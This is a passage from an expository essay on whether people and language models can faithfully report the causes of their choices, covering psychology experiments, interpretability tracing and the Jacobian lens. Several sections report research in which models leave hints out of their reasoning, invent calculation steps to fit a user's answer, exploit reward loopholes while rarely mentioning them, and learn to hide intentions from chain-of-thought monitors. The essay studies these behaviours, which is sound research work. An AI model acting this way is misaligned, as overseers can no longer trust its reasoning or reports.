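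People may also invent their reasons for real choices, but their explanations of swapped choices don't establish this. One participant explained a swapped choice by saying that she liked big eyes, which could be true of her taste even though it didn't explain this choice. Explanations of real and swapped choices would sound alike if both drew on the same tastes. Failing to notice the swap also doesn't show that participants never had access to their reasons. They answered while holding a photograph, and some of them may have known why they chose the first face until the second one replaced it.

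### Evidence for partial access

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick but had an expert interviewer help people describe some of their choices. With this help, people detected the swap 80% of the time, compared with about 20% in the original procedure. But dwelling on the face may have helped them remember it better, which is different from knowing why they chose it. To test more strictly whether people can learn to introspect, *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) suggests training their attention with something unrelated to the decision, such as a mindfulness course. If their reports then improved, better guessing would be a less likely explanation.

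In *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) used a brain-computer interface to track the internal evidence behind people's decisions while giving them deceptive feedback about what they had decided. The feedback affected people's reports more than the internal evidence did, though the evidence still had an effect. People who accepted false feedback were more confident than people who reported correctly, especially when their internal evidence had been weak and variable. A confident explanation may therefore be a sign that the person had little internal evidence to contradict the feedback.

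*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for introspective access. Each participant made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which varied on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Because the attributes changed between choices, the researchers could work out how much weight each person gave to each one. This largely answers Smith and Miller's objection, since the comparison is within one person.

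Participants then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between their reports and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

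They also ran a tougher version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. The outsiders saw all of a participant's choices and could earn a bonus for working out the weights. The outsiders' average correlation was still lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants must have known something that their choices did not reveal. This knowledge might have been a personal theory about their own tastes, but outsiders who resembled the participants in age, background and so on did no better than other outsiders.

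People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method out of six, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, which could have made those choices more deliberate than usual and so easier to report.

These results don't really contradict Nisbett and Wilson's, because the two sets of experiments tested different influences. People consider size and price when they choose a home, but an item's position on a table or a pair of words learned several minutes earlier can affect a choice without being considered. People seem to know a fair amount about how they weigh the things they consider, but little about influences they never consider. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they are attending to.

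### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can look inside a language model for the actual causes of an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it had to answer immediately. They found that the model worked along two paths at once.

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum of around 92.
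- The other path worked out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, which the model seemed to look up as if from a memorised table.

The model then combined the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. That method gives the right answer, but the tracing showed no carrying of a 1. The students made a similar mistake about Tide when they gave a sensible reason that anyone could have suggested.

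The model's answer was false as an account of what happened inside it. In fairness, "How did you get that?" is often a request to justify an answer. A teacher who asks it wants to see a valid method and would be puzzled to hear about a rough estimate of 92.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers produce such a tracing using a more readable substitute network, trained to imitate the original model. The tracing is therefore only a hypothesis until they alter the original model's internal state and see the predicted change in its answer. In their example, a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

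### Hints that models use and don't mention

The addition example is a single case, and tracing takes a lot of work. An easier method is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests of this kind. In one version, the right answer to every example question was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

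Those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are long out of date and had no training in reasoning at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models with such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and others were more troubling, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

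Chen and colleagues looked at cases where adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude disclosed the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and R1 did so in 39%. For the more troubling hints, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

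The design avoids much of the difficulty that Smith and Miller found in experiments on people. An experimenter can run a model again from a fresh start with the hint removed, whereas a student who has learned "ocean-moon" cannot unlearn it before naming a detergent. Models choose their words partly at random, so some answers would change between runs anyway, and Chen and colleagues corrected for this.

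When a model leaves out a hint, the steps it does write may still be true. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where a written step was false. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it that the user had got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5. The model worked backwards from 4, found that the cosine would have to be 0.8, and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers' tracing of the model's computation matched the steps it wrote. The same model can give true and invented accounts of its calculations in much the same style.

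Faithful and unfaithful reasoning are hard to tell apart just by reading. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tested several ways to detect unfaithful reasoning on five sets of examples. One was to have a language model read the reasoning and judge it. They measured the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples. On reasoning from Qwen3, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 and averaged about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

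For their own method, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly J-space words appeared in the model's activations at each stage of the reasoning, then trained a simple classifier on the pattern. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.75 on Qwen3 and 0.74 on Llama 3.1. In faithful reasoning, the activations stayed closer to words related to the problem's context, and words about checking became more prominent later. In unfaithful reasoning, the context words faded early and gave way to words about explaining and reporting, as if the model had switched from solving the problem to presenting a solution.

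The classifier is limited evidence for that interpretation because it learned from labelled examples and can be no better than the judgements behind the labels. At 0.75, it also gets about one example in four wrong. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often models disclose hints, so their results do not show whether newer models do so more often than the two that Chen and colleagues tested.

### Where the wrong explanations come from

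Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts when people will be right about their reasons and when they will be wrong. If a stranger walks up and hits you, you will dislike him and correctly say why, because the cause is obvious and plausible. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can describe to some extent how they weigh evidence, perhaps because their training included explicit rules for doing so. People go wrong when the real cause is something nobody would think of, or when another cause seems more plausible.

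A model can also draw on plausible explanations it learned from text that people wrote. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition and learns to do it through separate processes. It learned the explanation by imitating people who describe carrying the 1. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps led to the right next word, and nothing in that training required those steps to match the explanation.

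A model's borrowed theories are riskier than a person's because they are theories about people. A shopper who explains her choice with a theory about why people buy stockings is at least one of the people it describes. When a model says it added two numbers by carrying the 1, it is giving an explanation that was probably true of most people who wrote it down but can still be false of the model.

Later training can add to the problem if it rewards correct answers without checking the model's account of how it reached them. Chen and colleagues found that such training made Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclose hints more often at first, but the improvement levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. They also trained models in six settings where a loophole earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the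 settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

People sometimes have a motive for leaving out the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Training might similarly teach a model to leave out its reliance on a leaked solution if raters disliked answers that mentioned it. The hint tests cannot distinguish such a model from one that never learned to mention its sources. Šekrst and Geld see a common pattern in human introspective errors, unfaithful chains of thought and invented details in descriptions of activations, where people take words that accompany a process as a report on it.

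Better training might teach a model to use its earlier states when it explains a choice, because it still has them. But a person may have kept no record of what drove a decision, in which case questioning cannot recover it.

### When the written steps have to do the work

A model given a hint in a multiple-choice question can use it by picking the suggested letter, without writing anything about the hint. The low disclosure rates therefore come from a situation in which the model hardly needed written reasoning.

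*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that computes it. Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier experiments but made the unwanted behaviour harder, so that the model had to write out intermediate steps to manage it. Those steps exposed what the model was doing, and a monitor reading them could catch it. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated practice against the monitor.

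The addition example would probably look different under these conditions too. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two-digit numbers in a single pass, so its later account of carrying the 1 played no part in producing the answer. If it had to multiply two ten-digit numbers, it would probably need to write down partial products and add them up, and a mistake in one would usually make the answer wrong.

A simple way to check whether a model's written steps drove its answer is to have it attempt the task without them. If it does just as well, the steps may be only a justification. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a method based on this idea had a balanced accuracy of about 0.61 on Qwen3, slightly better than a judge that only read the text. It did fairly well on questions about logic and common misconceptions, but no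 better than guessing on hard biology questions.

The steps a model writes before its answer may not show how it reached that answer, even when it needs them to get there. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to solve two artificial problems by writing a row of meaningless dots before the answer. The transformers could not solve these problems without intermediate steps. The dots gave them extra positions at which to compute, but a reader could have learned nothing from them. However, the models were difficult to train to do this, and the result does not show that large models do it on their own.

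Written reasoning can also be necessary for the calculation but leave out the motive. Suppose a user suggests a conclusion and the model favours it for that reason. The model could then work out honestly, step by step, how to reach it. Each step would be true and the answer would depend on it, but a reader would not learn that the user's suggestion was why the model set out to reach that conclusion.

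## What is lost when a detailed state is given a few words

A model could admit in one sentence that it followed a user's suggestion. Other internal states are harder to report because nobody has a sentence that fits them. Someone who looks at a wall and says "blue" may be right without specifying which of thousands of blues she sees. Her report is faithful but incomplete, and information theory offers a way to measure how much detail it omits.

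### What a colour name can carry

The unit of information is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of a state, $H(S)$, is the average number of bits it takes to say which state it is. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, use entropy as a measure of how rich an experience is. If a speaker turns the state $S$ into words $W$, what a listener learns about $S$ is the mutual information:

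$$I(S;W) = H(S) - H(S\mid W) = H(W) - H(W\mid S) \le H(W)$$

$H(S\mid W)$ is the listener's remaining uncertainty about the state after hearing the words. Ji and colleagues propose it as a measure of ineffability, the degree to which an experience can't be described. $H(W\mid S)$ is the variation in word choice that the state doesn't explain, as when someone calls the same shade blue on Monday and green on Tuesday. Because $H(W\mid S)$ can't be negative, the listener never learns more about the state than $H(W)$, the entropy of the words.

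English has eleven basic colour names. If a speaker used them equally often, each would carry $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits. Picking out one of a million distinguishable shades takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. The name therefore leaves out at least 16 bits, and covers about 91,000 shades on average. Real speakers convey even less, because they use some names more than others and disagree about borderline shades. An adjective that split the remaining shades exactly in half would add only one bit, so the speaker would need 17 such adjectives, none overlapping in meaning, to identify a single shade.

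*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) compares the word "red" with the tens of megabits per second that flow through the optic nerve. It suggests that people find consciousness so puzzling because their words always leave so much out. But the optic nerve's data rate is a poor measure of what a report leaves out. As the witness's case showed, people have no access to most early visual processing, so they could never have tried to describe much of that signal.

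### Why a longer description may not help

Length alone doesn't stop words from conveying a detailed state. Five hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry about 8,300 bits, since each token can carry up to 16.6. Ordinary prose carries far less, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense, but even 1% of that total would be four times the amount needed to specify a shade of colour. Ji and colleagues make the same point by noting that even if a picture is worth a thousand words, people can say a thousand words, so the picture isn't ineffable.

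Web designers already have a short code for colours. It uses three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue, and its 24 bits can specify nearly 17 million colours. But someone who remembers a blue wall can't read those numbers off her memory, and most listeners couldn't picture the colour if she did. They lack a code in which both link the same words to the same fine differences. If both had the same paint chart in front of them, she could identify the colour by saying "number 412".

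A word can bring back a lot of detail when the listener already has that detail in memory. Ji and colleagues describe words as keys. A person's name doesn't describe her face, but it can call up the face in anyone who knows her. The name carries only the few bits needed to choose among the faces the listener remembers, and memory supplies the rest. The same name conveys almost nothing about how she looks to someone who has never seen her.

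According to *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024), a description can convey a new experience only if that experience resembles one the reader has had. For example, a person who knows cobalt blue and royal blue can easily imagine a shade between them. Ji and colleagues give a formal result in which the more two people's minds differ, the harder it is to communicate an experience between them.

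The philosopher Diana Raffman argued in the 1990s that memory prevents people from ever learning a fine enough code. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can tell two very similar shades apart when they see them side by side.
2. If they later see one of the two alone, they can't say which it is, because memory for colour is coarser than the ability to compare colours.
3. To use a name for a shade, a person has to recognise the shade when she meets it again.
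4. So nobody could learn to use names for the finest shades by eye, however many names the language had.

Raffman also applied the argument to music. A trained listener can hear that a violinist is playing an A slightly sharp, but can remember it only as an A. The paint chart isn't a counterexample, because it lets people compare shades instead of remembering them. A more serious objection is that noticing a difference between two shades may take less detail than registering each one exactly. The argument's first step therefore doesn't show that people have a separate, precise experience of every shade they can distinguish.

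Language models don't have this limit, because their earlier activations don't fade, but their states are large. One OLMo activation has 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each, or about 82,000 bits, so its digits could not all be written out in 500 tokens. This doesn't settle how much of the activation a description needs to preserve. Researchers can study that by rebuilding an activation from its description.

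### Seeing more letters than anyone can report

Detail can also disappear before the speaker looks for a word. People in vision experiments had insisted for decades that they saw more letters in a brief flash than they could report afterwards, and Sperling (1960) investigated this claim in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. Letters suit the question well because everyone has a name for each of them.

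George Sperling showed five people cards of symbols for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to write down everything they had seen. They got 4.3 symbols right on average. That average changed little when he put more symbols on the cards, arranged them differently, or varied the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds.

Sperling then asked for only part of the card, which now held three rows of four letters and digits. As the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone signaled which row to write down. People could not know the row beforehand, so he treated it as a random sample of what they had available. They got about three of the four symbols right in any row. Multiplying their score by three gives 9.1 of the 12 symbols, or 40.6 of the 53.6 bits on the card. By the same conversion, the 4.3 symbols of a full report are only about 19 bits.

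The surplus was gone within about a second. When the tone came one second after the card disappeared, people got 38% of the row right. That implies between four and five symbols across the whole card, hardly more than they managed in a full report. They could have reported almost any of the symbols, but not all of them, because the rest faded while they were dealing with the first few.

### Whether experience holds more than people can report

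Researchers disagree about what these people experienced. The philosopher Ned Block argues that experience "overflows" access, meaning that it contains more than a person can report or use in reasoning. On his reading, people who say they saw all the letters are right, because they experienced each one as a particular letter, even though only about four reached the memory used for reports.

Block's critics accept Sperling's numbers but reject this conclusion. Ian Phillips argues that the tone follows the card so closely that it may affect the experience itself. If so, people see one row clearly because they heard the tone, and they may never have seen the other two rows as clearly. Others think that people experience fragments of letters plus a general impression of a card full of them. In 2009, de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider put unexpected letter-like shapes in the parts of the display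 that people did not have to report, and people still felt that they had seen only letters. This is some evidence against Block's conclusion, although people may have seen the odd shapes and forgotten them at once.

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett object to the idea of experience that nobody can access. Any evidence that a person experienced a letter has to come from something the person says or does, and by then the person has accessed it. They conclude that no experiment could confirm that such experiences exist. That may be a fair complaint about the science, but it doesn't rule them out.

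*From structure to experience* describes the evidence for separating experience from access as still contested. Sperling's method can't settle the question, because every answer comes after the tone has directed attention to a row. But it does show that information about most of the letters survived for a moment and that most of this information never reached a full report. Whether "I saw all twelve" is a faithful report depends on whether people experience more than they can access, while "I can name only four" is faithful in either case.

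### A model that has the answer and gets it wrong

Language models can also hold information that their answers barely use. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 15 models the N-back task, in which they read a stream of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Some letters were lures, which matched a letter near that position but not at it. When N was 2, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of the lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

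A probe reading the same models' activations could tell real matches from lures almost perfectly. Gong scored the probe and the models by how often a randomly chosen match ranked above a randomly chosen lure, where 0.5 is chance. The median score was 1.00 for the probe and 0.63 for the models' own answers. Even when a model mistook a lure for a match, the probe usually classified it correctly.

The answer required only one bit, so the models didn't fail because they lacked words. The whole stream was still in the text, so nothing had faded as Sperling's letters did. Gong attributes the failure to interference from the other letters. Halving the trace of those letters' identities in the activations, while leaving the relevant letter intact, improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons. Sharpening the models' attention hardly helped.

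This method requires knowing in advance which letter matters, so it can test the cause but isn't a practical fix. The models are also small and old, with the largest at 14 billion parameters, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. But the interference persisted in the larger models, and removing it tended to help them more than the smaller ones.

### Losing detail and shifting it

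A person who remembers only that a wall was blue has lost detail, but her memory is still accurate. If she remembers a greenish blue wall as pure blue, her memory has shifted.

Mutual information does not help detect a shift. Suppose every shade in someone's memory moved the same distance towards red. A listener who knew about the shift could work out each original shade exactly, so no information would be missing, although every description would be wrong. In an example from Ji and colleagues, Bob nearly always thinks about Beethoven when Alice thinks and talks about tennis. Bob's thoughts would predict Alice's very well, but he would not have understood her. For communication between people, Ji and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the length of the shortest computer program that could rebuild Alice's state from Bob's.

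The same process can remove detail from a state and shift its content. Ji and colleagues model working memory as a system that settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. For example, people see the Necker cube, a line drawing, in one of two orientations and never as a mixture. Many starting states end in the same attractor, so the differences between them disappear. The attractor can also differ from the starting state, so the content shifts. On this account, much of the damage happens before anyone chooses a word, and the word labels the pattern that is left.

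Some evidence supports this picture. *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory* reports that visual memories drift towards a few stable values in both humans and monkeys. Monkeys have no names for what they see, so the drift does not require language. It may be useful, because the pull towards a stable value limits the random errors that build up while a memory is held. But the model of Ji and colleagues does not specify whether experience corresponds to the settled pattern or to the changing states before it, so the dispute about overflow remains open.

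### Labels on drawings and chairs

Words can also affect what people later draw from memory. In 1932, Carmichael, Hogan and Walter showed people ambiguous figures, gave each figure one of two names, and later asked them to redraw it. People drew an X-like shape more like a table if they had heard "table" and more like an hourglass if they had heard "hourglass". Online Learning College's *Carmichael, Hogan and Walter (1932)* reports 95 participants. About three-quarters of the drawings resembled the named object when people had heard a name, compared with 45% in a control group.

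A changed drawing doesn't prove that the memory changed. Lupyan (2008), in *From Chair to “Chair”*, cites two later studies that suggest it did not. Hanawalt and Demarest (1939) traced the effect to the moment of drawing, when people relied on the remembered word and drew a table. Prentice (1954) asked people to recognise the figures instead of drawing them, and the names made no difference.

Lupyan thought that naming might still alter memory for familiar, unambiguous objects. In his first experiment, 18 people saw pictures of chairs and lamps from the IKEA catalogue for 0.3 seconds each. They pressed a button to classify some of the objects as chairs or lamps, and to say whether they liked others. They then tried to tell the original pictures from close variants, such as the same chair in another colour. They recognised 62% of the pictures they had classified and 83% of those they had judged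 for liking. They mistook new pictures for originals about equally often in both cases.

Lupyan attributed the poorer recognition to a shift in memory towards the typical member of the category. Someone who calls a dining chair a "chair" may later remember it with armrests, because she knows chairs often have them, so the real chair no longer looks familiar. The shift should be largest for typical objects, because they activate the category most strongly. Classifying did reduce recognition of typical chairs and lamps more than unusual ones, which supports his explanation, since one might easily have expected the opposite.

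Another possible explanation is that people look harder at a chair when they have to decide whether they like it, and they did take about 0.08 seconds longer over that decision. Lupyan tried to rule this out by telling people which judgement to make only after the picture had gone. The gap shrank but did not disappear, with people recognising 65% of the objects they had classified and 75% of those they had judged for liking. In another experiment, he replaced classification with rating how typical the object was, which he expected to take longer than a liking judgement. People still recognised fewer of the objects they had rated for typicality, 75% against 83%.

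Later tests have supported the alternative. Richler (2010), in *Automaticity of Basic-Level Categorization Accounts for Naming Effects in Recognition Memory*, found that memory was just as poor when people processed objects at the level of "chair" or "lamp" without naming or classifying them. Richler argues that people recognise a chair as a chair automatically, so naming it adds little processing, whereas judging it adds more. In experiments with coloured silhouettes, remembered hues moved towards typical ones within minutes, both after naming and after liking judgements. Memory does seem to drift towards the typical, but there is little sign that naming causes the drift. The evidence that labels change what people draw is much stronger than the evidence that they change stored memories.

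Lupyan also suggested that his theory might explain why describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it. These later results make that explanation less likely, though writing about a face for five minutes is very different from pressing a button marked "chair".

### Contents that words handle badly

Some contents are hard to put into words because the speaker and listener lack a good enough code, and others because the speaker can't access the detail. The list below starts with the contents that a better code would help most.

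1. Graded quantities, such as loudness or confidence. "Quite sure" is vague, but a scale from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits if speaker and listener use it in the same way.
2. Fine shades of colour, taste or pitch. A chart or a set of samples provides a code while people have it in front of them, but they can't carry its finest steps in memory.
3. Relations among many parts, as in a floor plan or the plot of a long novel. A sentence can state any one relation exactly, but 20 parts form 190 pairs, and the listener has to remember the early sentences while taking in the later ones. A diagram avoids much of this.
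4. Whole configurations, such as faces. Two men can share every feature on a witness's list and still look different, because the list says little about how the features fit together.
5. Skills, such as telling mushrooms apart by eye or keeping a bicycle upright. The person may never have had the steps in a form that she could state, so new vocabulary would give her nothing more to say. Even a listener who understands perfect instructions still has to practise.

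## Which of a model's internal contents can reach its words

A cyclist cannot say how she keeps her balance, however many words she learns. Language models also depend on information that they cannot readily put into words, such as the length of the line they are writing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate the contents a model could put into words from the rest. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes verbalizable contents as information that a model does not output but could if asked.

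### From a small nudge to a list of words

Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks which words a model would become more likely to say, now or later, if one of its activations changed slightly. It works as follows:

1. Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and imagine a small change to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at that position and, through attention, at later ones.
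2. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size. A matrix called the Jacobian lists how far each number in the final activation moves per unit of change in each number of the earlier one.
3. Average these matrices over many positions and over a thousand samples of ordinary text.
4. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the fixed matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token.

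The average in step 3 is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is a position where it has an effect. Step 4 then gives each token $c$ its own direction at each layer, $v_{\ell,c} = J_\ell^\top u_c$, where $u_c$ is the token's row in $W_U$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, for small changes, no other push of the same size would raise the token's score more on average.

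To read an activation, the lens skips all the remaining layers and puts the averaged matrix in their place:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model always applies before scoring tokens, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because a single text would be misleading. Suppose a text asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In that text, strengthening the model's representation of a spider makes it more likely to say "8", so a Jacobian from that text alone would link spiders with the number. Most texts lack this link, but in them the same change still makes the model more likely to say "spider". The average keeps this general tendency and mostly removes links specific to particular texts.

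Older methods also translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer, as if every layer represented information in the same way. This works near the end of a model but mostly gives noise in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by predicting the model's final output, and it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer. On a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens showed "red" from just over a third of the way through the model.

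The Jacobian lens is a crude approximation because it uses one fixed matrix for every text. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret its output as an estimate of the words to come, which they break down into predictions that look only a short way ahead and involve few concepts. They also found that a simple change to the method made it significantly better at finding the correct intermediate concepts, so the original lens must miss some of them.

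### What counts as the J-space

A model has many more tokens than an activation has numbers. The word directions therefore overlap, and with enough of them one could rebuild any activation at all. To say that a state "consists of word directions" would exclude nothing, so Gurnee and colleagues limit how many may take part. The J-space at a given layer contains every point of the form

$$\sum_{c\in S} a_c\,v_{\ell,c}, \qquad a_c \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k$$

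where $S$ is a set of tokens, $a_c$ is the weight on each one, and $k$ is the largest number of tokens allowed, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point. Whatever remains after subtracting it lies outside.

The same list of numbers can carry both a part inside the J-space and a part outside it at once, so the J-space is not a separate compartment of the model. Its boundary also depends on $k$, whose value Gurnee and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

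### Swapping soccer for rugby

In the simplest test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category and then name it. Asked for a sport, it said "Soccer", and the lens already ranked "Soccer" highly just before the answer. The researchers then exchanged the soccer and rugby components of the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The two columns of $V$ are the word directions for the two sports, $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amount of each direction in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. The swap leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After it, the model output "Rugby".

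This result is close to guaranteed, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. Some other direction might represent soccer equally well and influence the report equally strongly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space part made of 16 word directions and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

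They ran a similar test on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. In the spider question, the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, they estimated a vector for the intermediate concept by averaging over prompts that implied it in different ways, then split that vector too.

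| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest answers | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space components held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 59% overstates how often the model's report changed, because it includes cases where the new item only reached the top five. The researchers also rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so the rescaling strengthened it considerably. The comparison shows that a change of a given size works much better inside the J-space, but it doesn't show that the small part normally has more influence than the large one.

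The last row is better evidence. If changing the remainder affects the report only when the J-space can also change, the remainder probably acts by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. The remainder had more influence on two-step questions than on naming, and a little of that influence remained when the J-space could not change.

The two-step questions are also some evidence that the lens does more than find words the model is about to say. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to have used the spider before it had worked out the number. If the animal swap worked only because the spider direction contains a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

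One swap can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about each. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them by directions that don't match the words for them. The experiment can't tell which.

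### How much fits, and at what depth

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain has many specialised processes that run without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. According to the theory, this workspace has limited capacity and contents enter it suddenly, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for both properties in Claude.

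In roughly the first 38% of the model's layers, the lens shows mostly noise. From there to about 92% of the way through, it shows abstract content that persists from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it shows the token the model is about to produce.

The early noise may come from the lens, since those layers are furthest from the output and a single averaged matrix probably describes their effects worst. An experiment with blended words gives some independent evidence, because its main measurement did not use the lens. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries, in sentences such as one about where someone's sister wants to travel, and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This closely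 resembles the settling into stable patterns that Ji and colleagues propose for human working memory.

Anthropic invited two founders of the theory's neuroscientific version to comment on a draft. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, objected that the draft had not shown sudden entry. The blending experiment was one of the additions that followed. The commentary still lists sudden entry as not yet fully demonstrated.

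They also considered the J-space's capacity surprisingly high. Gurnee and colleagues had estimated it by reconstructing an activation from word directions, adding one at a time until the next improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The typical result was about 25 directions, compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. But these 25 never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

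But 25 directions amount to fewer than 25 ideas. When the model had read only "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". In lists of animals, nearly all of the 80 words appeared in the J-space within the first few items, including animals the model had not reached yet. The model was representing the category, and the lens spread it over many names. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma across layers 38 to 92, and a single layer held one or two. Dehaene and colleagues had suspected that the method inflated the count, and they suggest treating the J-space as holding a single state of mind or context.

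The model's limit is less like human memory limits than it looks from the numbers. A word counted as "present" if it ranked in the lens's top 25 at some layer, so a different cut-off would give a different count. The model can also still attend to every word in the list, including those that have dropped out of the top 25, whereas Sperling's volunteers could not go back to letters that had faded.

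Depth also affects what a word direction does. In another experiment, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. When the researchers removed the France direction between layers 38 and 54, the model could still say which country the sentence described, but when told to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often as before. Removing the direction between layers 75 and 92 made "France" less likely under both instructions. In the earlier layers, then, having "France" in the J-space seems to help the model avoid saying it, so a word's presence in the J-space does not mean that the model is about to say it or is inclined to.

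### Saying French while writing Spanish

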